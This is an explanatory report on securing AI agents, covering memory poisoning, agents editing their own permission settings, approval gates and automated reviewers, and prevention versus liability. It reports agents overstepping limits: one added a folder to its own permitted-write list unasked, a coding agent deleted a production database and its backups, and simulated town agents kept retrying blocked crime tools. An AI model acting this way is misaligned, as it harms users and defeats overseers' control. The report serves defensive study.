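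Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that poisoned memories changed the behaviour of ten undefended models in 55–67% of cases. Screening each note for suspicious content as it was written stopped many single false records. It often missed claims that an attacker had split across several innocent-looking notes, and notes that did nothing until a particular task came up.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports a similar problem with plain false statements, which contain no instructions for a filter to detect. Poisoning 1.2% of a memory store with such statements cut accuracy on a memory test from 85% to 30%, even though the store's filter caught 83% of ordinary indirect injections. Ranking memories by how trustworthy their source was made no measurable difference.

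Source labels work much better when they determine what a memory can be used for. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), the harness set each memory's authority based on its source when the agent saved it. Across eight models, none of 1,152 attacks succeeded, compared with 38.2% without the defence. The agents completed just as many ordinary tasks.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested whether a model could simply read the labels and act on them. Six models each worked through 60 simulated office sessions five times, with 150 planted items in total.

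| Model | Attack success with no defence | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by the harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but the next model may not follow them. The 5% that remained under enforcement came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, Llama's figure rose to 15%.

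Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement left every model handling only 86% of requests correctly on its own. That was 3 to 14 points lower than with no defence, largely because the user had to confirm genuine facts from outside. Labels without enforcement lowered the rate further for some models, by up to 30 points. That system merged trusted notes with untrusted ones, so the user's own statements became untrusted and expired. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

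### Agents that edit their own limits

Some harnesses let an agent change its own settings, a kind of memory that controls what later runs may do. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) studies one such harness, Dispach. The study followed an incident in which an agent without permission to write to a user's home folder added the folder to its own list of permitted locations. The user had only asked it to create a file.

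Hossain and Mahmud protected six settings, including where the agent may write, who may message it and which commands it may not run. They wrote six requests that described a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, and six that named the change directly. Another six asked for harmless changes that should succeed. For each request, they recorded whether the model tried to change a protected setting and whether the change ended up in the file. GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model, handled each request six times under most conditions.

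| Protection | Protected changes saved, requests describing a goal | Protected changes saved, requests naming the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the protected settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Check when the agent writes a setting | 0 of 36 (3 attempts) | 0 of 36 (23 attempts) |

Each prompt worked only on requests with similar wording. A prompt that combined both wordings still let through 4 of 36. Across two models and two versions of the write-time check, agents attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. If they had attempted none, the lack of saved changes would be little evidence that the check works.

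In the requests that described a goal, loosening a limit was the shortest way to do what the user had asked. The models weren't seeking power on their own initiative. The check blocks these changes even when the owner requests them in conversation, because the tool can't distinguish the owner from a stranger. An owner who wants a looser limit has to edit the file.

The check covers only one tool. An agent with a command line could rewrite the settings file directly, and Dispach let agents turn the command line on. The settings therefore need to be stored where the agent's code can't change them. Shah and Kathrotia recommend the same for approvals and audit logs.

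### Memory that agents share

A bad note does more damage when several agents read it. If the shop's refund agent writes that a supplier accepts all returns without inspection, the agents that handle purchasing and accounts may all act on it.

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate stores for each agent's private notes, lessons shared by all agents, background archives and the state of current projects. A note enters the shared store only after a person, or an automatic test if the claim is easy to measure, has checked the evidence for it. The record shows who drafted and approved the note, and a correction replaces the old version without erasing it, so people can see what went wrong.

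The evidence comes from one running system and includes no comparison group. Before the system had these rules, three false but plausible entries stayed in its memory until an audit found them. That shows the problem is real, but not that human approval is the best solution. Approval is slow, and the approver can be biased or become a bottleneck.

Sharing less also has a drawback, because agents that keep everything private repeat each other's mistakes. If they share everything, though, they may lose their specialised roles and all make the same error at once. A single agent faces a similar trade-off. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories more freely improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more openings.

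If the shop wipes the refund agent's notes after every conversation, returning customers have to explain their problems again, and the agent can't notice that one person has reported five broken lamps in a month. The shop can safely keep some of this information by having the refund function record each claim in the order database. The agent can then look up how many claims a customer has made without relying on notes influenced by customers' messages.

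## How are severe or irreversible actions held back?

Most of the refund agent's mistakes are minor or easy to fix. If it pays a false claim, the shop loses $60, and if it saves a false note, an employee can delete it. A high-impact action is one that causes severe or hard-to-reverse harm even if it happens only once. An action's rank depends on how much harm it does, whether anyone can undo it, and how many people it affects.

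| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading one order record | Little, unless the data leaks | Nothing to undo | One customer | Low |
| Sending a message | A false promise, or a leak | No, though it can send a correction | One customer or the whole mailing list | Low to high |
| Committing to a supply contract | Up to the contract's value | Only if the supplier agrees or the terms allow it | Two companies | High for large sums |
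| Deleting the order database | The business stops | Only from a backup the agent couldn't reach | Every customer | Very high |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) combines severity and reversibility in a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers depend on) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Contracts are hard to reverse because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a company can't cancel a commitment to another organisation on its own. It needs cooperation, a dispute process or the courts.

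In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was working on a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, and used an access token with broad permissions from the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the agent treated the deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

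A limit of one deletion a day would have allowed this, because the agent needed only one. The usual remedy is to restore a backup, but the agent had also deleted the backups stored with the database. Railway eventually recovered the data, but by then the deletion had disrupted PocketOS's customers.

### From removing the ability to recoverable deletion

The strictest measure is to give the agent no way to perform the action. In an experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an agent tried to use an administrative function that purges a calendar. A gate in front of the function blocked it seven times, even when the agent presented an administrator's token it had found in a backup file. The token didn't help because the gate blocked the operation itself, regardless of the credential.

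If the agent sometimes needs the action, the shop can require two people to approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this in 1975 under the name "separation of privilege", with the example of a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys to open. The second approval adds little if the second person assumes the first has already checked the action.

A single approval is quicker and far more common. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It also requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks.

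The agent can also prepare an action without executing it, for instance by drafting a contract for an employee to sign. Software can also test commands before they take effect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sandbox and gives an automated approver a short report of its effects. In one test, a user asked for a database update that also dropped three tables. Claude Code's automatic approver allowed the command, but the approver with the report blocked it because the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part the user needed. Sandbox tests are less useful for emails and payments, whose main effects occur outside the sandbox.

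A delay leaves time to cancel an action after the agent has committed to it. Recoverable deletion, for example, hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway already gave people who deleted data through its website 48 hours to recover it, but the programming interface that the agent used erased data immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway has since applied the 48-hour period to both. Replit, another hosting company, now keeps deleted databases for seven days, a change announced in Palmer (2025).

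The waiting period before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice. If the period is 48 hours, a database that an agent deletes on Friday evening is permanently gone by Sunday evening, possibly before anyone returns to work. The agent must also be unable to empty the trash or shorten the period. Even with these safeguards, customers lose access until someone restores the data, and delaying deletion can't undo a data leak.

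### A purchase and an outdated limit

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace for several days. Partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

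Suppose the price was $14,000 and the manager lowered the limit on Wednesday. Write *L(t)* for the limit at time *t*. On Monday the agent established that

14,000 ≤ *L*(Monday) = 20,000,

but it committed on Thursday, when *L*(Thursday) was 10,000 and the purchase was no longer allowed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Checking every hour would make it less likely, but the limit could still change between the last check and the commitment. The service that places the order should therefore read the current limit and commit in a single step, much as a lock does for a shared budget.

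This check is still needed when there is a spending threshold. Suppose purchases above $5,000 need a manager's approval, and the manager approved the $14,000 deal on Tuesday. By Thursday that approval is as outdated as the agent's own check, so the ordering service should test the deal against the current limit too.

A cooling-off period gives the company another chance to stop the deal. If the deal becomes final only after 24 hours, the service can notify the manager on Thursday and check the limit again on Friday before it pays. But the supplier has to agree to this in advance, or it may ship the servers on Thursday night. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents exchange a structured statement of the terms before committing, so a person can see exactly what each side believes it is agreeing to.

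### How well people review

An approval gate helps only if the person rejects the wrong actions. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code in May 2026 and a 97% rate in August. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm give coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Two such reviewers working independently would both approve about 75% (0.864²) of the dangerous commands.

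The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than developers with their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated alternative. But researchers elsewhere have also found that human review is weak. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, and 12 of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

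Another group in Yan's study could set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Yan assigned later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. It is still evidence that giving people fewer prompts doesn't automatically make them more careful with those that remain.

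Whether reviewers catch unsafe requests also depends on what the approval prompt shows them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the file contains raw invoices. In a study with 80 volunteers, those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. The rate fell to 33% when the prompt included a full log of earlier steps and the user's original instructions, and to 24% when it also stated the combined consequence of the steps. The difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance. The more detailed prompts took about twice as long to review, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with them.

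Experienced users often stop reviewing individual actions. According to Anthropic figures reported in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, up from about 5%. Approving actions automatically and interrupting when needed may be a sensible way to supervise edits that a developer can undo, but an interruption can't stop a deletion that has already finished. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

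### Automated approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain prompt injections. A fast first pass flags doubtful calls, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second pass cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software refers the decision to a person.

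This reviewer caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 91%. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misread something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history.

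Auto mode did better on the commands Anthropic had shown the paid testers, blocking 89%. The testers refused only six commands that it allowed, so having them check its decisions would have added little.

An independent test gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that the automated reviewers in Claude Code, Qwen Code and Codex approved 54%, 80% and 93% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. These actions were much harder to recognise than the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, and the agent included a colleague's files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

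Stronger models didn't consistently help, but stating the missing rules did. When the researchers added a sentence such as "delete only files owned by alex", miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer legitimate actions. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the rules in the request. For the shop, writing down which records an agent may delete could therefore help more than buying a better reviewer.

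### Fewer approvals or fixed prohibitions

The argument for fewer approvals is that human attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that prompts a person to review five actions with one that does so for hundreds. The second covers more actions, but by the three-hundredth prompt the person may be approving everything by reflex. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) add that people who approve every meaningful action are still operating the system one click at a time. They would reserve human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

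Some decisions do need a person. Wang and colleagues argue that a request can be ambiguous in ways no model can resolve, because only the user knows what they want. The unstated rules in Yang and colleagues' test are an example. But the paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so a short list of approvals isn't enough by itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing users more clearly what an action will do and whether it can be undone. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and occasionally inserting a request that should be refused, to check whether the reviewer notices.

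A fixed prohibition doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Willison distrusts protections that rely on AI because their results can vary, and prefers fixed limits on files and network connections. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026, but it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A prohibition also blocks the rare legitimate case, but this matters little when the agent's job never requires the action. The refund agent has no reason to delete the order database, so the shop should remove that ability instead of asking an employee to refuse each request. If the shop ever needs to delete the database, an employee can do it. Erasing one customer's record at their request is a legitimate task, and a mistake can be undone if the deletion is recoverable. A $14,000 contract needs a person's approval because the supplier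 may not let the shop out of it.

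## When is it better to prevent harm than to punish it?

When the shop can't stop a violation, it may still be able to penalise someone for it afterwards. Economists have compared prevention with punishment for decades, mostly in cases where people or companies cause the harm, such as pollution, fires and car accidents. Their models show when the threat of a penalty is enough. Some of the assumptions behind those models don't hold for AI agents, usually in ways that favour prevention.

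### When a penalty deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economics essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from anything else they could do with their time and money. Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *p* the probability of detection and punishment, and *S* everything the violator then loses, including any of the gain it has to give back. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the violation is worth *g* − *pS*, so the threat deters it when

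*pS* > *g*.

Suppose a supplier's agent can gain $100 by billing the shop for a lamp it never sent, and the shop detects one false bill in five. To deter this, the sanction has to exceed $100/0.2 = $500. A $400 fine would cost the supplier only $80 per false bill on average, which leaves a profit of $20. If the supplier spends its gains at once and has only $50 left to lose, the expected sanction falls to $10. Better auditing can't fix this, because even if the shop detected every false bill, the supplier would gain $100 and lose only $50.

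Because detection is expensive, a government might prefer to catch few violators and punish them severely. In Becker's model this works if violators are indifferent to risk, since halving the probability of punishment (*p*) and doubling its size (*S*) saves money on policing and leaves the expected punishment (*pS*) unchanged. But research on people cited by Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggests that a likely punishment deters better than a harsh one. In practice, punishment is often unlikely. In New South Wales, Australia, legal action starts within 90 days for about 21% of thefts from a person. Even if all those cases ended in punishment, a thief who took $100 would have to lose more than $476 for the expected punishment to exceed the gain.

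### Punishing the agent or its owner

Becker's condition assumes that the violator can foresee the sanction and has something to lose. An AI agent usually has no money to lose. The shop can suspend it, delete it or take away its tools. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that agents do not fear punishment, may not remember it, and act on a prompt and a profile instead of their own interests.

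Even an agent that would respond to a penalty may not remember it from one round to the next. Johnson (2026) makes this point in *Deliberative Curation*, which proposes rules for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, and concludes that sanctions have to work as access controls that the system enforces. For example, if an agent that issues refunds starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, a warning won't change what it does later, but removing its refund tool will stop the refunds whether or not it knows why the tool is gone.

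In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic about deterring agents directly. They argue that a capable agent with a goal, conscious or not, will avoid acts if the sanction for them would set back that goal. Experiments so far have had mixed results. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that penalties reduced collusion between agents in a simulated market, but penalties had no visible effect on the agents that Hyland-Wood and colleagues sanctioned.

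Even an agent that responds to penalties is hard to punish if nobody can tell which agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to improve a family's internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Deleting one of the remaining copies would punish software that may have had no part in the decision.

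Arbel and colleagues argue that the law has to connect an agent's action to a responsible person, which they call thin identity. To deter agents themselves, it also has to identify a lasting unit with stable goals, which they call thick identity. They propose a new kind of company that AIs would run and identifiable people would own. It would hold its own money and computing power, so damages would reduce the resources its AIs need. The proposal depends on those AIs having fairly coherent goals and protecting the company's resources, which nobody has tested at that scale.

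Holding the owner liable is simpler, because the owner has assets, remembers past penalties and controls the harness. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the shop's agent will leak customer data and cause $20,000 of harm, and a 40% chance that the victims could trace the leak to the shop. The shop's expected liability is

0.05 × 0.4 × $20,000 = $400 a year.

The shop would pay $300 a year for a sandbox that prevented the leak. The sanction would then have led to an ex ante constraint without anyone deterring the agent. But the shop would not pay $600, even though the sandbox would prevent an expected $1,000 of harm. Liability motivates owners to install limits only when the limits cost less than the damages the owners would otherwise expect to pay.

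*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals by legal scholars to hold developers liable for defective design, or to make them give up profits they earned unjustly at others' expense. Either would give developers a financial reason to build safer products, but the law has no established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents.

Arbel and colleagues don't think owner liability is enough. An owner may be insolvent, abroad or impossible to find, and owners who fear liability have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace. Even a careful owner may not be able to predict what an agent will do. Arbel and colleagues compare relying on owner liability to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's violent rampage but not the employee. This gap is real, but punishing the agent isn't the only way to fill it. An owner can often remove an agent's ability to make a particular tool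 call, which an employer can't do with an employee's ability to commit violence.

### Four considerations

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability after an accident and safety rules that apply beforehand.

| Consideration | Favours limits in advance | Favours liability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the risk | The rule-maker knows more than the person acting | The person acting knows more |
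| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed everything the person owns | The person can pay in full |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can't tell who caused the harm | Victims can easily identify who caused it |
| Administrative cost | A barrier is cheap | Checking every act is expensive and harm is rare |

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) uses an exposed live wire to show why knowledge matters. A government that doesn't know how likely people are to step on the wire will find it hard to set a penalty for leaving it there, but can easily penalise an injury. If the government knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users don't, banning the product makes more sense. The shop has both kinds of problem. Its payment service has a record of the price of every order, so it can block refunds above that price. It has no record of whether a lamp arrived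 broken, so the shop may do better to pay plausible claims and pursue the false ones it discovers.

A person who can't pay for a harm may still be able to pay a smaller penalty for the act that risks it. In Shavell's example, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 but has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law imposes a penalty only when harm occurs, the person needs assets of at least 500 to be deterred, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If the law reliably penalises the act itself, assets of 50 are enough. Similarly, a fine for running an agent without a sandbox could deter an owner who could never pay for a major leak.

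In legal terms, someone is judgment-proof if they can't pay for all the harm they cause. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, large firms can be judgment-proof too, and studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that this weakens deterrence. One remedy is liability insurance, which has to be compulsory because a firm gains little by insuring itself against damages it would never pay. An insurer that expected to pay for an agent's mistakes would have its own reason to insist on spending caps and backups.

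Some harm cannot be compensated, however rich the owner is. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when victims receive only partial compensation, for instance after a death or serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient and adding safety rules may be better. The argument seems to extend to an agent that destroys the only copy of a family's photographs.

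Shavell uses the example of a reservoir to show why prevention can be better when violators are hard to catch. Finding out who polluted the reservoir may be almost impossible, but a fence keeps everyone out. Victims of AI agents often have the same trouble identifying who is responsible. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity, and a new instance can claim to be any agent.

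For human conduct, liability is usually cheaper to administer than prevention. Shavell writes that society could put a police officer in every car to stop bad driving, but this would be absurdly expensive. Acting only after accidents is far cheaper, since most dangerous driving harms nobody. Prevention is cheaper for AI agents because the harness already handles every tool call, so it can check each refund against the order price at almost no extra cost. This advantage is lost when a check needs a person's judgment, as with the approval prompts that Claude Code's users came to accept almost automatically.

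The speed of AI agents is another reason to prevent harm rather than punish it. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. A penalty for a first offence can normally prevent a second, but Malhotra's clean-up agent did all its damage in 90 seconds, before anyone could have punished it.

### Using limits and liability together

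Safety rules and liability fail for different reasons, so each can make up for the other's weaknesses. Shavell (1983) argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that regulators know too little about each party's risk, so a single standard is too strict for low-risk parties and too lenient for high-risk ones. Liability fails because some parties are never sued or can't pay. If both apply, the standard can be modest, because liability gives parties that could cause a lot of harm a reason to do more than the standard requires.

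Fire safety combines rules with liability. A regulator can easily check that a restaurant has sprinklers, but can't watch whether the staff leave oily rags in a cupboard. The sprinkler rule protects customers even if the restaurant has too little money to fear a lawsuit, while the threat of a lawsuit makes wealthier restaurants careful about the rags. Similarly, a marketplace for AI agents could require every participant to have a spending cap and leave each owner liable for how it tests its agent and words its prompts.

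*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; final version 1990) gives a reason to combine regulation with liability even when every violator can pay and every victim sues. Under a negligence rule, an owner pays for an accident only if a court decides that the owner took too little care, and owners often can't know in advance how much care the court will require. The paper's example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology, and AI agents are probably in a similar position now.

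In a small example of their model, an owner can put no limits, basic limits or strong limits on an agent. The owner believes the chance that a court would find these precautions inadequate is 80% with no limits, 40% with basic limits and 10% with strong limits. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Limits | Cost of limits | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Owner's expected cost, liability alone | Owner's expected cost, liability and a legal minimum |
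| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | Not permitted |
| Basic | 10 | 40 | 50 | 26 | 42 |
| Strong | 30 | 10 | 40 | 31 | 32 |

Strong limits are best for society, but under liability alone the owner chooses basic ones, because they give the lowest figure in that column, 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26.

Now suppose a regulator sets a legal minimum slightly weaker than the basic limits, and the owner concludes that no court will accept less. If the owner had thought there was a 50% chance that the court's standard would be below this minimum, ruling out those cases doubles the probability of every stricter standard. The chance that a court will reject basic limits rises from 40% to 80%, and the chance that it will reject strong limits from 10% to 20%. Strong limits are now the owner's cheapest choice, even though the legal minimum is weaker than basic limits.

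For this reason, Kolstad and colleagues concluded that when liability also applies, the legal minimum should usually be below the level of care that is best for society. A stricter minimum would push owners to spend more on precautions than the extra safety is worth. In their model, a minimum can also do harm when owners know the court's standard fairly precisely. These owners may already take too much care, because a little extra frees them from liability altogether, and a legal minimum makes them take even more. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998) later completed the argument by adding one mild assumption.

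The effect of a minimum standard depends heavily on whether owners believe that meeting it protects them from lawsuits. If they do, they will do no more than it requires. Kolstad and colleagues wrote that no court of their day accepted compliance with a regulator's standard as a complete defence. Lawmakers who introduce minimum limits for agents would need to keep compliance from becoming one.

### What prevention blocks and what it misses

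A rule written in advance applies to a whole class of actions, including useful ones. Shavell gives the example of a government that can't tell which gun owners will threaten someone. That government may do better to punish people who make threats than to stop everyone from carrying a gun. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, removing agents' ability to change data stopped most attacks but also most of the ordinary work.

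Liability also allows a violation when complying would cost more than the harm it prevents. Shavell calls this an escape hatch in contract law, because a company can break a promise and pay for the loss. Suppose a supplier's agent has promised the shop 50 lamps by Friday, and a flood closes the road. A helicopter could deliver them on time for $9,000, but a late delivery would cost the shop only $400. Both companies are better off if the supplier delivers late and pays the $400. A rule that forced the agent to deliver on time at any price would waste $8,600.

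Rules also miss harms that nobody foresaw. A refund ceiling doesn't stop an agent from insulting a customer or promising free repairs for life. Liability for harm can cover such cases without anyone listing them in advance, and it gives the owner a reason to look for dangers the rules omit.

Whether to block an action depends on the likely harm and on what the shop would lose by refusing legitimate requests. Let *p* now stand for the probability that a request is harmful, *H* for the harm it would do, and *B* for the value of the action when it is legitimate. Allowing the request is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* on average, and blocking it is worth nothing. The shop should therefore block it when

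*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*,

which is the same as *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If *B* = 1 and *H* = 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Suppose 0.05% of requests are harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, five do 5,000 in harm and the others are worth 9,995, so blocking them all would lose more value than it saved. If 0.2% are harmful, 20 requests do 20,000 in harm and the rest are worth only 9,980, so the shop should block the action even though 99.8% of requests are legitimate.

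The shop will rarely know *p* that precisely. Even after 3,000 harmless requests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%. A better check can separate risky requests from safe ones, so that the shop blocks only the risky ones and the estimate matters less. The formula also gives the same weight to one loss of 1,000 as to 1,000 losses of 1, which is wrong if the large loss would bankrupt the shop.

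If the shop can undo 90% of the harm, *H* falls from 1,000 to 100 and the threshold rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. The shop can then allow requests that are up to ten times as likely to go wrong. Recoverable deletion therefore makes an agent more useful as well as safer, because the shop can refuse fewer legitimate deletions.

### Throttling and suspension

Some sanctions also prevent further harm. Becker notes that prisoners can't commit offences outside prison, and he lists the temporary suspension of a driver's licence among common punishments. The equivalents for an AI agent are suspension and throttling (lowering its rate limit after misconduct).

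After a suspicious refund, the shop could cut its agent's token bucket from 10 refunds to 2, and the refill rate from 2 a minute to one every ten minutes. The agent could then make at most 2 + 3 = 5 refunds of $50 in half an hour, cutting its maximum payout from $3,500 to $250. This limit would hold even if the agent didn't remember the incident. If the agent belongs to another company, that company would also lose business from the throttling, so it would have a reason to fix the agent even if it had no cash to pay a fine.

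Past misconduct also helps with the problem of knowledge. Courts usually issue an injunction, an order to stop an activity, after earlier behaviour has shown the activity to be dangerous. The same reasoning can justify suspending an agent even if the suspension deters nobody. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is under an attacker's control and half of its requests are harmful, while only one in 10,000 of the other agents' requests is harmful. The chance that an unknown agent's next request is harmful is about 0.06%, which is below the 0.1% threshold. After the agent makes one harmful request, the chance that it is under an attacker's control rises to about 83%. The chance that its next request is harmful rises to about 42%, so the shop should suspend it at once.

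The response can become stricter with each violation. Johnson's protocol includes graduated sanctions of this kind, an idea he takes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. The protocol also includes a way to distinguish broken agents from hostile ones. A broken agent needs repair, and penalising it further achieves nothing. Johnson's simulation never triggered the sanctions, so it provides no evidence about how well they work.

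An agent can escape suspension by returning under a new name, so a ban costs a violator at most what it costs to replace the banned identity. If a marketplace charges $5 to register a new agent, and a new agent loses about $60 of business before it can trade normally, a ban costs at most $65. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected sanction is $13, too little to deter a $100 fraud. To deter it, the replacement cost would have to exceed $500, and honest newcomers would have to bear that cost too.

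The marketplace could instead reduce what a newcomer can gain. In Johnson's design, new agents have their contributions queued for extra scrutiny and can't review other agents' work until they have built up a record. If similar limits kept a newcomer's gain from any one fraud below $10, the expected sanction of $13 would be enough to deter them. Established agents have more to lose from a ban, since they would have to start again under those limits. The marketplace could also ban an agent's owner, if it can verify who the owner is.

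Throttling and suspension start only after something has gone wrong, so they suit harm that builds up through many small actions. But an agent that deletes the order database does all the damage in its first offence, and suspending it afterwards doesn't restore the database. These penalties can also fall on the wrong agent if the evidence is poor, or if an attacker has tricked an honest agent into a violation.

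## What do experiments show about limits and sanctions on LLM agents?

Becker's condition specifies when a penalty should deter someone who weighs gains against losses. Experiments that penalize agents running on large language models (LLMs) have had mixed results. Hyland-Wood and colleagues made the most direct comparison of penalties with ex ante limits. They put ten agents in a simulated town and varied how the town dealt with crime.

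### A town with four crimes

The town is a rebuilt version of Emergence World, an earlier simulation whose source code is not public. In the original, ten agents running on one of xAI's Grok models became extremely violent, and all died within four simulated days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used only Grok agents because they wanted the hardest case.

Each agent follows a written character profile and takes one turn every simulated hour. It has 39 tools, most of them for ordinary activities such as talking, working and voting. Four tools are for committing crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Agents earn credits by working and spend them on energy, which they need to survive.

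In Study 1, the researchers ran the town three times under each set of rules, for three simulated days. With no enforcement, agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes per run. When software kept a signed record of every action but did nothing with it, the average was 8.7. That difference means little, because individual runs without enforcement ranged from 0 to 33 crimes. When software refused every call to a crime tool, agents committed no crimes.

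The zero follows from the design, since the refused calls never took effect. Agents still made 87 blocked attempts, 75 of them in a single run, so being refused didn't stop them from trying again. Blocking calls didn't guarantee a healthy town either, as only three agents survived in one of the three runs because the others ran out of energy.

Other versions of the town allowed each crime a limited number of times, based on Australian crime rates or a multiple of them. No run exceeded its limits. But in one run with limits set at 30 times the Australian rate, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching.

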